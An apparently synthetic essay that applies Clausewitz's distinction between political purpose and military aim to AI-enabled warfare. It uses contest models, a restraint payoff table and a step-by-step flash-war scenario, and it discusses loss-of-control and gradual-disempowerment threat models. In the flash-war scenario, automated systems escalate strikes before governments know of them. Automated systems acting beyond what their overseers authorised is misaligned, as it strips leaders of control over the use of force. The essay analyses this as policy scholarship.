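# Political Ends and Military Objectives in Automated Warfare

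## Clausewitz on purpose, aim and means in war

A government goes to war for a political result, such as a safer border or a different regime next door. Its armed forces pursue narrower objectives, such as defeating an army or capturing a port. In the best-known account of how the two fit together, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) argued that war serves a political purpose and that military objectives are subordinate to it. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find targets, recommend strikes and draft plans, partly because their rivals do. This raises the question of whether leaders still choose what a war is for, how much to sacrifice for it and when it ends, or whether the need to beat an automated opponent leaves them no real choice.

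Smith (2020), in *Clausewitz's Definition of War and its Limits*, counts at least twenty times that Clausewitz was in combat between 1793 and 1815. Clausewitz wrote most of *On War* between 1816 and 1830 but died before he could finish revising it, and his widow, Marie, began publishing the manuscript in 1832. In a late note, he wrote that he regarded only the first chapter of the first book as complete, so that chapter deserves more weight than the unfinished ones.

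### From political purpose to military aim to means

In *On War*, Clausewitz defines war as an act of violence intended to compel an opponent to do our will. He uses separate German words for three things that are often conflated in English. The political purpose (*Zweck*) is the state of affairs a government wants from the war. The military aim (*Ziel*) is what the armed forces must accomplish in the fighting to achieve that purpose. The means (*Mittel*) are the fighting and the troops, weapons and supplies it uses up.

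Suppose state A wants a province that belongs to its neighbour B. The purpose is that A governs the province and B puts up with it. The simplest military aim is to occupy the province, in which case purpose and aim coincide. Clausewitz gives the conquest of a province as an example of this. But mountains and fortresses may make the province very hard to take. A's generals might then try to seize something A can trade in peace negotiations, such as a port on B's far coast, or try to defeat B's field army. Clausewitz calls such a substitute an equivalent, and he warns that it sometimes has to be much larger than the thing the government wants, so A may have to threaten B's capital to get one province.

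To make B give in, A has to put B in a position that B considers worse than losing the province. The position must not look temporary, or B will hold out for better conditions. A military success that doesn't change how B compares the two brings A no closer to the province. Clausewitz's own example was Napoleon's campaign of 1812, in which capturing Moscow was useful to Napoleon only if it got him the peace he wanted, and it did not.

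The purpose also sets the scale of the effort. If A asks for little, B will probably resist less, so A needs less force and will drop the claim more readily if things go badly. But Clausewitz adds that the purpose sets the scale only through its effect on the people who have to make the effort. Where two populations already hate each other, a trivial quarrel can lead to violence far out of proportion to it.

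The means also influence the purpose. Clausewitz writes that the purpose is "no despotic lawgiver". It has to suit the available means and may change as they change, although it remains the first consideration. If A's army can take only the western half of the province, A's government may reasonably settle for that. This is a large concession, since automation is a change in the means. On Clausewitz's terms, then, a government can adjust its demands to what automated forces can do without losing control of the war, provided the government itself makes the adjustment.

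Clausewitz explained the relation by comparing war to a language. *Logic and Grammar* (2020), published in The Strategy Bridge, gives his wording as "Its grammar, indeed, may be its own, but not its logic." The grammar is the set of regularities peculiar to fighting. For example, an advance weakens as it goes forward, and a defender in a good position needs fewer men than the attacker. Political leaders cannot change these regularities. The logic is the reasoning that makes the fighting worth doing, and it comes from outside the fighting. A's staff can use the grammar to work out that they need the bridge before the town, but they can't use it to work out whether the province is worth twenty thousand dead.

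Clausewitz accepted that political considerations do not determine where sentries are posted. He thought they belong in the plan of a war or a campaign, and often even in that of a battle. He also thought ministers need some knowledge of military affairs. Without it, they give orders that do not produce the results they intended, much as people who speak a foreign language badly fail to say what they mean.

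### Limited war and war to overthrow the enemy

In a note of 1827, Clausewitz said he would revise his book around a distinction between two kinds of war. In a war of overthrow, the attacker wants to destroy the enemy politically, or at least to leave it defenceless and force it to accept whatever peace the attacker offers. In a limited war, the attacker wants some territory on the frontier, either to keep or to bargain with. A's war over the province is limited, but it may not stay limited. A's generals may conclude that B will never give up the province unless B collapses, or each side's efforts may force the other to match or exceed them, a process Clausewitz called reciprocal action.

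In a war of overthrow, the military aim and the political purpose are nearly the same, so the war looks purely military. Clausewitz insists that it is as political as a limited war, because the circumstances that call for it are among those statesmen have to consider. In a limited war, the aim and the purpose diverge, and political direction becomes more visible because someone has to keep the forces from doing all they could.

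Neither limited war nor overthrow is the same as "absolute war", a phrase readers often associate with Clausewitz. Smith prefers to translate it as "pure war", meaning war without real-world conditions, and stresses that Clausewitz considered it a logical fantasy. Bassford (2023) argues that Clausewitz had long abandoned the term, and that it confuses readers because the posthumous text kept his discussion of it. The distinction between limited war and overthrow holds on both accounts, since governments have attempted both kinds of war.

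Clausewitz thought that the first and most decisive judgement a statesman or general makes is which kind of war he is entering. The American war in Vietnam shows how this judgement can go wrong. Echevarria, Smith and colleagues write in *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* that American strategists of the early 1960s sorted wars into total, general, limited and revolutionary, and treated the categories as mutually exclusive. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and later Henry Kissinger, the National Security Advisor, had good reason to fear escalation and tried to fight a limited war. The strategist Robert Osgood had listed six requirements for such a war, including few major participants, a contained area and a small commitment of resources on each side. Only three of the six held in Vietnam (restricted objectives, open communications and limits on the physical scale of the conflict),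 and those only inconsistently. Hanoi, meanwhile, combined general, revolutionary and limited campaigns, and Washington's choice of a limited purpose could not make Hanoi adopt one too.

### Policy, politics and two different claims

Clausewitz's most famous sentence describes war as a continuation of *Politik* by other means. The German word covers both "policy" and "politics", and English translators have to pick one. Smith takes policy to mean the aims and ambitions of individual states, and politics to mean large-scale human interaction. *Clausewitz and the politics of war*, an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, extends the second sense to struggles for power at home. Its examples include the Argentine junta, which invaded the Falklands in 1982 to make itself more popular, and Lyndon Johnson, who put winning elections ahead of winning in Vietnam. The article also traces the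 word through Clausewitz's manuscripts, where he began with the "natural interest of states", moved to *Staatspolitik* (state policy) and settled on plain *Politik* only after 1827, when he wanted one idea that also covered wars rulers fought out of private ambition and vanity.

Political control of a war therefore need not be wise or public-spirited. A leader who fights to stay in office has a bad reason but still chooses what the war is for.

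We should therefore also separate two claims. The descriptive claim is that war is always political, because it grows out of relations between and within political communities and alters them. The normative claim is that policy ought to govern a war from the first plan to the peace. Smith reads Clausewitz as making the normative claim, that governments ought to treat war as an instrument of policy, not that it necessarily is one. *Clausewitz and the politics of war* emphasizes the descriptive claim, citing the historian Hew Strachan's view that Clausewitz meant to describe war and that later strategists turned the description into a doctrine. The first chapter gives some support to both readings. On either reading, a war can be political even when policy does not govern it.

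Nuclear war is the clearest case of a war that could have political causes and consequences without anyone governing its course. Smith points out that it would probably consist of a single short blow with existing weapons, with no campaigns and no political direction of a sustained effort. Clausewitz considered a similar possibility in the abstract when he wrote that if war were a perfect and unrestrained release of force, it would push policy aside at once, like a mine that can explode only in the direction its builders have prepared. He rejected this picture because real wars release their violence in pulses and last long enough for a guiding intelligence to direct them. This is a factual claim that a sufficiently fast war could falsify.

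Clausewitz described war as a trinity of passion, chance and policy, in which policy never acts alone. He associated passion, the hatred and enmity that drive people to fight, mainly with the population; chance with the commander and the army; and policy, the use of war as an instrument of reason, with the government. He argued that a theory that ignores any of the three, or fixes their proportions in advance, will contradict the facts.

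Some critics think that even this overstates the role of reason. Smith cites John Keegan, who thought war reaches into parts of the human heart where rational purpose dissolves, and Martin van Creveld, who argues that fighting can be a source of joy. Smith grants that Clausewitz has little to say about why societies might value war for its own sake. This is a fair criticism of how Clausewitz describes war, although his trinity included passion from the start. It doesn't weaken his demand that political purpose guide war, because a government has more reason to keep hold of that purpose if people sometimes enjoy fighting.

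### Three choices and four checks

Governing a war in this sense means choosing war aims, acceptable costs and termination conditions. War aims are the political purposes a government adopts for a particular war, whether or not it states them publicly. Despite the name, they belong with the political purpose, not the military aim. Acceptable costs are the losses, civilian harm, expense and risk of escalation that the government will bear or inflict for its war aims. Termination conditions are the terms or circumstances under which it will stop fighting. Together these choices make up goal-setting, as distinct from deciding how to fight.

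In the war over the province, A's cabinet might decide that it wants only the province, that it will not shell the towns or risk drawing in B's ally, and that it will stop when B signs the territory over or when A's own losses pass a certain figure. These choices depend on one another, since a government that values its purpose less will accept fewer losses for it and stop sooner. They can also become inconsistent, as when A keeps its war aim but lets its losses grow. Or A may achieve its military aim by occupying the whole province in three weeks, but still have to decide how to end the war because B expects to be stronger in a month and refuses to sign. Clausewitz works through nearly this case and finds that the logical course for A is to attack again before the month is up.

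Software can be used in such a war in several ways, which leave different decisions to people. A decision-support system gathers information and recommends targets or plans, which people approve or reject. A's officers might get a ranked list of B's artillery positions and decide which to strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A's officers decide only whether to activate it and what limits, if any, to set beforehand on the area, the duration and the type of target. Automated planning breaks an objective into tasks and assigns forces to them. If a commander reviews the plan before anyone acts on it, this is a form of decision support. If the tasks go straight to the units, people set only the objective and the constraints.

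None of these systems, as defined, chooses a war aim. A government could nevertheless sign every order and have very little say, so a signature is weak evidence of a choice. Four checks give better evidence:

- There were alternatives at a bearable price. If A must strike tonight or lose its army, the decision to strike is barely a choice.
- A different choice would have changed what the forces did. If the cabinet forbids strikes on the towns and the forces go on hitting the same targets, its choice had no effect.
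- The leader understood the situation. Prussia went to war with Napoleon in 1806 with 100,000 men, and Clausewitz doubted that it would have done so had it foreseen its own ruin. The choice was open enough, but Prussia's leaders did not know what they were choosing.
- The leader could revise the choice during the war. Clausewitz wanted the chief commander to sit in the cabinet so that soldiers and ministers could decide important matters together, and he thought this workable only when the government was close enough to the front to settle things without serious loss of time.

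A choice can pass these checks to varying degrees, and a government may do well on its war aims and badly on its termination conditions. Prussia in 1806 and the United States in Vietnam failed the check on understanding, and AI played no part in either failure. Automation can be blamed for a failure in a later war only if the leader would plausibly have had more of a choice without it.

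## The argument that rivalry dictates the aim

A rival can narrow a government's choices even without automation. Clausewitz explained how in the first chapter of *On War*, and recent writers on AI have made much the same argument about automated forces. In both versions, governments end up doing whatever brings victory, regardless of what they first wanted from the war. A simple model of a contest helps show when this conclusion holds.

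### Clausewitz's three reciprocal actions

Clausewitz pictured war as two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other, and asked what each would have to do if only the match mattered. He found three ways in which each side's conduct would drive the other's.

The first concerns force. If A fights without regard to bloodshed and B holds back, A gains an advantage. B then has to fight as hard as A, and only the other side's resistance limits what either does. Clausewitz thought it absurd to write a principle of moderation into the theory of war itself. When armies spared prisoners and towns, he attributed this to the societies that sent them.

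The second concerns the aim. A wants to disarm B so that B has to comply, and B wants to do the same to A. Until A defeats B, B may defeat A, and then "he will dictate the law to me as I did to him". So A has to try to overthrow B even if A only wanted a province, because anything less leaves B able to overthrow A.

The third concerns effort. To beat B, A must match its effort to B's power of resistance, which Clausewitz expressed as the product of B's means and strength of will. A can roughly count B's means, but it can only guess at B's will from B's motives. A then increases its effort enough to exceed B's, B does the same, and each increase leads to another.

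The reciprocal action over the aim matters most for political control. A government that has to fight harder or spend more than it wished can still keep its original goal, but if it has to overthrow its neighbour to be safe from it, it has acquired a new goal for reasons unrelated to the province. Clausewitz acknowledged this when he wrote that the law of the extreme had to some extent "usurped the place" of the political object. He was describing his own abstract reasoning, and he went on to explain why real wars fall short of the extreme.

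### The argument applied to automated forces

With automated forces, the argument runs as follows:

1. Automation wins. Forces that use AI to find targets, plan and strike will defeat otherwise equal forces that rely on people.
2. Restraint slows automation down. A government that requires human approval for strikes, puts targets off limits or pauses to negotiate gives up part of the advantage.
3. Rivals will not wait. If one government accepts such restraints, its opponents will go ahead without them.
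4. Therefore governments will give up every choice that costs them advantage.

The first three statements show only that restraint has a drawback, which a government might decide to accept. The conclusion also requires that the harm from defeat always outweigh the value of the restraint.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give an early statement of the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They argue that sensors produce more information than commanders can absorb, so commanders use AI to make sense of it. This speeds up the fighting and leaves people less time to judge what is happening, so they hand over more decisions. In a fictional example, military leaders insist for years on keeping people involved in major decisions, then gradually give AI control over retaliation because they fear a surprise attack. The leaders would all prefer every country to automate less, but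 they don't trust their adversaries to hold back.

The leaders in that story weigh the danger and decide to automate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds a selection process, which makes any one leader's decisions matter less. Those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement eventually lose their place to those who don't. For example, countries that rely on people for defence might fall behind countries that give more power to AI systems.

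Kulveit and colleagues also apply the argument to goals as well as methods. They think states have served their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and because soldiers can refuse orders. A state that no longer needed its people might pursue its own survival and power instead. Their closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and has less reason to answer to its citizens. This parallel gives the mechanism some support, but a state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers is still only a prediction.

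Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply this account to armed forces in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They expect military leaders to conclude "inevitably" that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, and they note that failing to adopt such systems may look irresponsible. This adds domestic pressure to the pressure from abroad, since a minister who refuses a faster system will have to explain the refusal if the war goes badly. They argue that as AI systems take on more, operations become too opaque for people to oversee, and that in extreme cases a state might put its military AI systems ahead of human welfare. They support this sequence with reasoning but no data, so "inevitably" is too strong.

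Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) gives more evidence that officials believe their rivals will not wait. It reports that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Officials act on such predictions even though they could be wrong.

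*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and treats the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as confirmation. One side's drones put immediate pressure on the other to field its own, no international authority could enforce restraint, and earlier discussions about governing such weapons became irrelevant. This is good evidence that a weapon spreads quickly between two armies fighting a war both consider vital. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because an army can copy its opponent's drones without its government changing what it wants.

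### A contest between two equal sides

Whether defeat costs more than a restraint is worth depends on the stakes, the restraint and the kind of fighting. Economists who study conflict have a formula that makes it possible to compare them. Suppose A and B fight over a prize worth V to each of them, where V is the difference in value between winning and losing. If A has strength s and B has strength t, A's chance of winning is

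$$\frac{s^m}{s^m + t^m}$$

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. If A is twice as strong as B, A wins about 67% of the time when m = 1 and about 97% of the time when m = 5. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls this exponent the technology parameter, and describes a contest as "rich-rewarding" when it is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1. Only the ratio of the two strengths affects the chances of winning, so they stay the same if automation doubles the strength of both armies.

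The economist Hirshleifer notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the result can represent either each side's probability of victory or its share of the prize. In the war over the province, a result of 0.5 could mean an even chance of winning the whole province or the certainty of getting half of it.

Now suppose each government has a restraint it would like to keep, such as a rule that an officer must approve every strike near a town. Keeping the rule is worth R to a government because it saves lives or preserves allies' goodwill. It also cuts that government's strength by 20 percent, since some targets escape while the officer decides.

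If A keeps its rule and B has none, s = 0.8 and t = 1. With m = 1, A's chance of winning is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.444. Without the rule it would be 0.5, so the rule lowers A's expected winnings by about 0.056V. With m = 5, 0.8 is raised to the fifth power, which gives about 0.328. A's chance is then 0.328/1.328, or about 0.247, and the rule lowers A's expected winnings by about 0.253V.

If B does keep its own rule, A gains exactly these amounts by dropping its rule, because A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.556 in one case and to 0.753 in the other. A should therefore drop the rule whenever R is below the cost, and keep it whenever R is above the cost, no matter what B does. The same goes for B. Take V = 100, R = 10 and m = 5:

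| | B keeps its rule | B drops its rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rule** | A 60, B 60 | A 34.7, B 75.3 |
| **A drops its rule** | A 75.3, B 34.7 | A 50, B 50 |

If B keeps its rule, A gets 75.3 by dropping its own and 60 by keeping it. If B drops its rule, those figures are 50 and 34.7. B faces the same payoffs, so both drop their rules and get 50 each. Each side then has the same chance of winning as when both kept their rules, but has lost the 10 that its rule was worth. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It disappears when m = 1, because dropping the rule then gives A 55.6 instead of 60 if B keeps its rule, and 50 instead of 54.4 if B drops it, so both sides keep their rules.

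The table also shows that the argument depends less on the premise about rivals than the British official's remark suggests. A would drop its rule at m = 5 even if it were certain that B would keep its own, and would keep its rule at m = 1 even if it were certain that B would not. B's conduct changes A's odds but not which choice is better for A. This is exactly true only when the sides are equal; otherwise, how much a side loses by restraining itself depends somewhat on what its rival does. B's conduct matters more if A can make its own restraint conditional on B's. Two governments that can check on each other might then both keep the 60, which is the argument for agreements between rivals.

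Each side would like the other to keep its rule. Fujimoto and Benz reach a similar idea for a different reason. They suggest that each nation might insist on its adversaries keeping people in control of their forces, because fully autonomous systems might pursue military objectives without human compassion, which makes an adversary's officers the lesser danger. They call this counterintuitive, but it makes sense in the contest, since a rival that restrains itself is easier to beat.

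So far the two strengths have been fixed independently of the rule. If each government can buy strength, Clausewitz's reciprocal action over effort appears. Suppose m = 1 and each unit of strength costs one unit of value. When both sides have strength s, A gains V/(4s) per unit of added strength. A stops buying when this falls to 1, at s = V/4, and B does the same. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each still wins half the time. The spending is wasteful, but it stops, and it halves if both sides value the prize half as much.

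*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes a similar formal model of the race to build powerful AI, which Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. Several competitors each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the one with the highest score develops the technology. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning, and each cut encourages the others to follow. If the winner avoids disaster, it receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, so e is the difference between winning and losing. If e were zero, nobody would gain by winning or have a reason to cut safety. As in the contest between A and B, the pressure comes from how much worse it is to lose.

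### Where political choice survives

One test of whether a government really chose its aim is whether it had alternatives with bearable consequences. The rivalry determines how much the government would lose by taking an alternative, and that loss is small in three kinds of case.

In the first case, the stakes are limited. With R = 10, A keeps its rule as long as V is below 180 if m = 1, but only below about 40 if m = 5. If automation raised m from 1 to 5, it would therefore force A to drop the rule in wars where V lies between about 40 and 180. A would still keep the rule in smaller wars, and would have dropped it in larger ones even without automation. The values 1 and 5 are illustrative, not measured, but any increase in m creates such a middle range, and one can blame automation for the loss of the restraint only in that range.

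Restraint also survives when it barely weakens an army. A side whose rule cuts its strength by 2 percent loses only about 0.025V even when m = 5, a tenth of what it loses under the 20 percent rule. How much a rule weakens an army depends partly on engineering and partly on the enemy. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. Such jamming would make a drone useless if it could attack only under direct control, even if that restraint had little effect otherwise.

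In the third case, advantage is indecisive, either because m is low or because the two sides are far apart. If A is twice as strong as an unrestrained B and m = 5, the 20 percent rule lowers A's expected gain by only about 0.057V, since A will probably win regardless. It lowers the weaker side's by about 0.02V, since that side will probably lose regardless. The pressure to drop restraints is greatest between near-equals. Even between equals, no restraint can lower a side's expected gain by more than half of V, so a side that values a restraint at more than that will keep it however decisive an advantage becomes.

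In the contest, a side with half its rival's strength gains very little by removing a 20 percent handicap. This seems to conflict with a common worry about weaker states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. For automation to appeal to a weak state, the stakes would have to be much higher, or the state would have to expect automation to help it far more. Both are plausible for nuclear forces, because a weak state may fear for its existence and may also think a guaranteed launch would deter its enemy. The appeal would then come from the stakes and the particular weapon, and only slightly from the pressure to match a rival's speed.

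These results depend on the assumption that the ratio of strengths decides the outcome. Hirshleifer also considers a version in which the difference between the two sides' resources decides it, and the chance of winning follows an S-shaped logistic curve. If both armies double in size, a rule that cuts one side's strength by 20 percent leaves the same ratio but twice the difference. The same restraint therefore lowers that side's chance of winning by more after a military build-up, even if neither side pulls ahead. If wars work this way, there is a better reason to expect restraints to disappear as both sides automate.

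Leaders influence V by choosing their aims. A government that wants the province has less to gain than one that wants to annex its neighbour, and it can accept more restraints. But V also includes what happens to A if it loses, and that depends on B. Suppose A values the province at 100 and would simply go without it after a defeat. With m = 1 and R = 10, A keeps its rule. Then B's government announces that if it wins it will depose A's government, which A's leaders count as a loss of 400. V rises to 500, and A drops the rule because it would lose about 28 by keeping it. This is a numerical example of Clausewitz's reciprocal action over the aim, and it is the clearest way a rival can take a choice from a government whose own aim has not changed.

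This also works in the other direction. If A convinces B that it wants only the province, B has less to lose and may keep its own restraints. But A can't secure that restraint alone, since B may not believe the promise, or may value the province so highly that the promise makes no difference.

### Whether "winning" has any content of its own

So far V has stood for whatever the two governments want, and the premise that automation wins doesn't specify what that is either. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a series of virtual dogfights in 2020 in which an AI agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. A dogfight has a winner because everyone agrees beforehand what counts as winning, but there is no such agreement in a war. If A's automated forces destroy all of B's artillery in a week, A has won if it wanted B to stop shelling the border, but may have achieved nothing if it wanted B to sign over the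 province.

This is the most serious objection to the argument. A choice can put a government at a disadvantage only in relation to its aim, so a political decision about the aim has to come before anyone can say which restraints set the government back. Some restraints are also part of the aim. If A wants the province with its towns standing and its people willing to live under A's rule, an officer's veto over strikes on towns doesn't slow A's progress toward that aim. V and R are separate in the contest for convenience, but a government may count the same surviving town under both.

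Someone who accepts this can still defend the argument on the grounds that military strength is useful for almost any purpose. Faster targeting helps A whether it wants a province, a treaty or to be left alone, so A may feel pressure to automate before it has decided what it wants. This defence is right about which systems governments buy in peacetime. It is weaker once a war begins, because A can then judge each use of those systems by what it wants from B.

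The more ambitious defence is that survival defines what winning means. Realist theories of international politics commonly assume that states want at least to survive. If so, winning always means at least not being destroyed, and no government has to decide this. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar assumption when they write that those who fight a conflict often view it as an existential struggle. The selection process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would give the same result without anyone's consent, since states that put something else first would disappear.

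But most wars don't threaten the losing state's existence. The United States lost in Vietnam and Argentina lost the Falklands, and both states survived. The Argentine junta lost power, though, which raises the further question of whose survival is at stake. A government, a state and a population can fare differently in the same war. Leaders who fight on to save their own positions may describe this as national survival, but they are making a political choice.

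An example from Hendrycks and colleagues shows that the goal of survival also does not settle what a government should do. They imagine leaders who think that more autonomous weapons carry a 10 percent chance of a loss of control that could end in extinction, and that forgoing them means a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They argue that rational leaders may accept the 10 percent risk.

This gamble is rational only if defeat would itself come close to annihilation. Suppose defeat is worth 0, victory 1 and extinction −x, and make the most favourable assumption, that the weapons guarantee victory unless the disaster happens. Refraining is then worth 0.01 and going ahead is worth 0.9 − 0.1x, so going ahead is better only if x is below 8.9. In a war over a province, no sane government would say that the gap between defeat and extinction is less than nine times the gap between victory and defeat.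 Even a government that cared only about its people's survival would refuse the gamble if they could expect to live through a defeat.

In some wars, rivalry does dictate the aim. If B intends to destroy A and will accept nothing less, A's aim is to survive, and its leaders have little left to decide about what the war is for. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They also hold that one can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The choice of survival as a goal is close to a foregone conclusion for A's leaders, so they don't control that goal in this sense. They may still be able to choose whether to seek allies, which of B's people to spare and what peace to offer if B's government changes its mind.

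## What has kept wars limited, and what automation changes

Clausewitz did not expect real wars to reach the extremes to which his three reciprocal actions lead. He wrote that both sides would go that far only if the war had no connection with their earlier dealings, if a single decision or several simultaneous ones settled it, and if its result already took account of the political situation that would follow. Real wars don't meet these conditions. He also argued that friction, poor information and the strength of the defence keep armies from doing as much as they could. Automation weakens some of these limits but has little effect on others.

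### Clausewitz's brakes on escalation

Governments that go to war usually know each other. If state B has dealt with state A for years, it can judge from A's conduct how far A is likely to go, so it need not prepare for the worst A could do. Automation makes part of this judgement harder. B can still infer A's motives from its speeches, budgets and negotiations, but it can learn little from last year's exercises about how A's drones will behave if A's engineers have since retrained the software. Hendrycks and colleagues add that military strength depends on how well a force adapts to new technology. That is difficult to judge from outside, so a state may wrongly conclude that the military balance has shifted and that it could gain from a war.

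A war also takes more than one blow, because a country can't use everything it has at once. An army can march immediately, but fortresses, rivers and population stay where they are, and allies often join only after the fighting has begun. Since a later battle may go better, governments hold something back in the first. Clausewitz noticed that when one side then does less out of weakness, this can give the other a real reason to limit its own efforts.

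Clausewitz conceded that a war would shrink to a single decision if both sides could mobilize all their means at once. Automation brings armed forces somewhat closer to this. A needs weeks to call up and transport its reservists, but it might launch ten thousand stored drones in one morning. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that such swarms could attack from several directions at once and adapt together as the enemy responds. If A expects the first morning to settle the war, it has every reason to prepare as fully as it can, because it will have no chance to correct anything it left out. But B's territory, factories and allies would still matter the next day. This restraint therefore weakens most for small countries, which Clausewitz had already treated as an exception because the first act of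 a war might cover their whole territory.

The third condition fails because a defeated state often sees its defeat as a passing evil that later politics may repair. Automation mostly doesn't change this. If B loses the province in a week, it can still look for allies and wait for a change of government in A. It may even accept the loss less readily than after a long war, since most of its people will have suffered little. Automated surveillance might help A hold the province, but B's defeat would then last longer, not become final.

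Clausewitz also had to explain why armies are inactive for so much of a war. If waiting helps one side, it should hurt the other, so one of them should always want to attack. He answered that defence is the stronger form of fighting. A side that expects to be weaker next month has a reason to attack now, but attacking would mean giving up the advantage of fighting from prepared ground. That advantage may outweigh the strength it will lose by waiting, in which case neither side attacks. Automation could shift this balance either way. In Ukraine, drones that watch the front have made it dangerous to mass troops for an attack, which helps the defender. A swarm that could overwhelm prepared positions would help the attacker, giving a side that expected to weaken good reason to attack immediately.

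Poor information has a similar effect, because commanders who know little about the enemy tend to overestimate him and wait. Hoffman, in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution* (2017), expects AI to give commanders clearer intelligence and to reduce their biases. That would weaken this restraint, because a commander who can see that the enemy is weak has less reason to wait. Hoffman also expects more miscalculation where an enemy has tampered with the data. This is worse than ignorance, because a commander with false data may attack with confidence. He cites the historian Williamson Murray, who argues that no amount of computing power can anticipate how an enemy will adapt. Murray is probably right about adaptation, but sensors can still locate the guns an enemy already has.

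Clausewitz used "friction" to mean the many small difficulties, such as bad roads, tired men and late orders, that separate real war from war on paper. Hoffman expects automation to reduce the friction that comes from fatigue and fear in combat, but to add new friction from mechanical failures, algorithms that degrade, and systems that learn behaviour their users did not intend. The new friction doesn't restrain a war in the same way, because faulty software may keep firing at the wrong targets at full speed, whereas a tired battalion stops. Total friction could therefore stay the same but restrain war less.

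### How a flash war would start

The strongest claims about automation concern the time these restraints give leaders to think. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes a 2017 definition of "hyperwar" by John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company. They define it as a conflict in which people are almost entirely absent from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so responses become nearly instantaneous. In a separate piece, Husain and Allen predict that people will give broad instructions while machines plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of decisions without further input.

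Allen and Husain both regard this speed as an advantage to seize. According to a summary of their talk in *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), Allen argued that rapid American decisions would force opponents to cut their own decision time to zero, which would lead to their moral collapse. On this view, the United States should adopt the technology early. Husain has a commercial interest in that advice, and it overlooks the possibility that an opponent with no time left might hand its decisions to software instead of collapsing.

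A hyperwar could be one that both governments want. A flash war is an escalation that neither ordered. Tshilidzi Marwala gives the central mechanism in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026), and in the dispute over the province it might work like this:

1. During a tense week, A's government authorises its software to answer any launch within ten seconds, because B's launchers will have moved by the time an officer has looked at the evidence. B's government does the same.
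2. A's software estimates a 70 percent chance that B will attack and moves A's launchers into firing positions as a precaution.
3. B's software classifies this movement as preparation for an attack and moves B's launchers too.
4. A's software counts B's movement as confirmation of its estimate. A stray drone or a faulty sensor then sets off the first launch.
5. Each system answers the other's strikes, and the two cabinets learn of the first exchange after the twentieth.

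Up to the fourth step, each side has responded only to a prediction about the other. Marwala calls this "algorithmic anticipation".

Speed alone does not make an exchange of attacks grow. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that a feedback loop can dampen behaviour as well as amplify it, and that speed matters because it leaves people less chance to react. Suppose each side answers an attack with one k times as large, so that the nth reply is kⁿ times the size of the first attack. If k = 1.2 and the sides reply once a day, the attacks grow about sixfold in ten days, and both cabinets have that long to stop. If they reply every ten seconds, the formula gives an attack about 56,000 times the size of the first after ten minutes, though in practice both sides would have run out of weapons long before then. If k = 0.8, replies at the same pace shrink to less than a tenth of the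 size of the first attack within two minutes.

A government can influence k before a crisis by deciding how strongly its forces should reply. This is a political choice, and a government that makes it carefully keeps more control than the word "hyperwar" suggests. But it can't set k alone. If both governments tell their software to reply in exact proportion, and each system overestimates incoming attacks by 20 percent, k is 1.2 even though neither government chose that value.

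Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had air and missile defences with automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because people are too slow to stop several incoming missiles. Armed forces have rarely used those modes in combat, and American Patriot batteries were involved in friendly fire incidents in 2003. He imagines that degree of automation spreading along a whole front, but several decades from now. People would then be like coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but can't step into the play.

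The American Security Project expects machines to take over tactical decisions and people to keep the strategic ones. This division works only if tactical decisions have no strategic consequences. A strike on a radar is a minor tactical success if the radar guides anti-aircraft guns, but it may look like the start of a nuclear attack if the radar also detects missiles. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) argues that if long and careful thought makes governments more likely to back away from nuclear war, faster conventional fighting removes some of that protection.

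### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

No flash war has happened, so writers on the subject usually use the stock market as an analogy. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already more than 4 percent below the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. These figures come from a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures markets.

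WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the loop. A large investor used an algorithm to sell futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought the contracts for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling raised trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders traded contracts among themselves because few other investors wanted to buy. By 2:45 p.m., according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion, of the 75,000 it was meant to sell.

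The futures stopped falling when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving investors time to enter, change or cancel orders. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators describe the same sequence. The SEC later worked with the exchanges to add pauses for individual shares.

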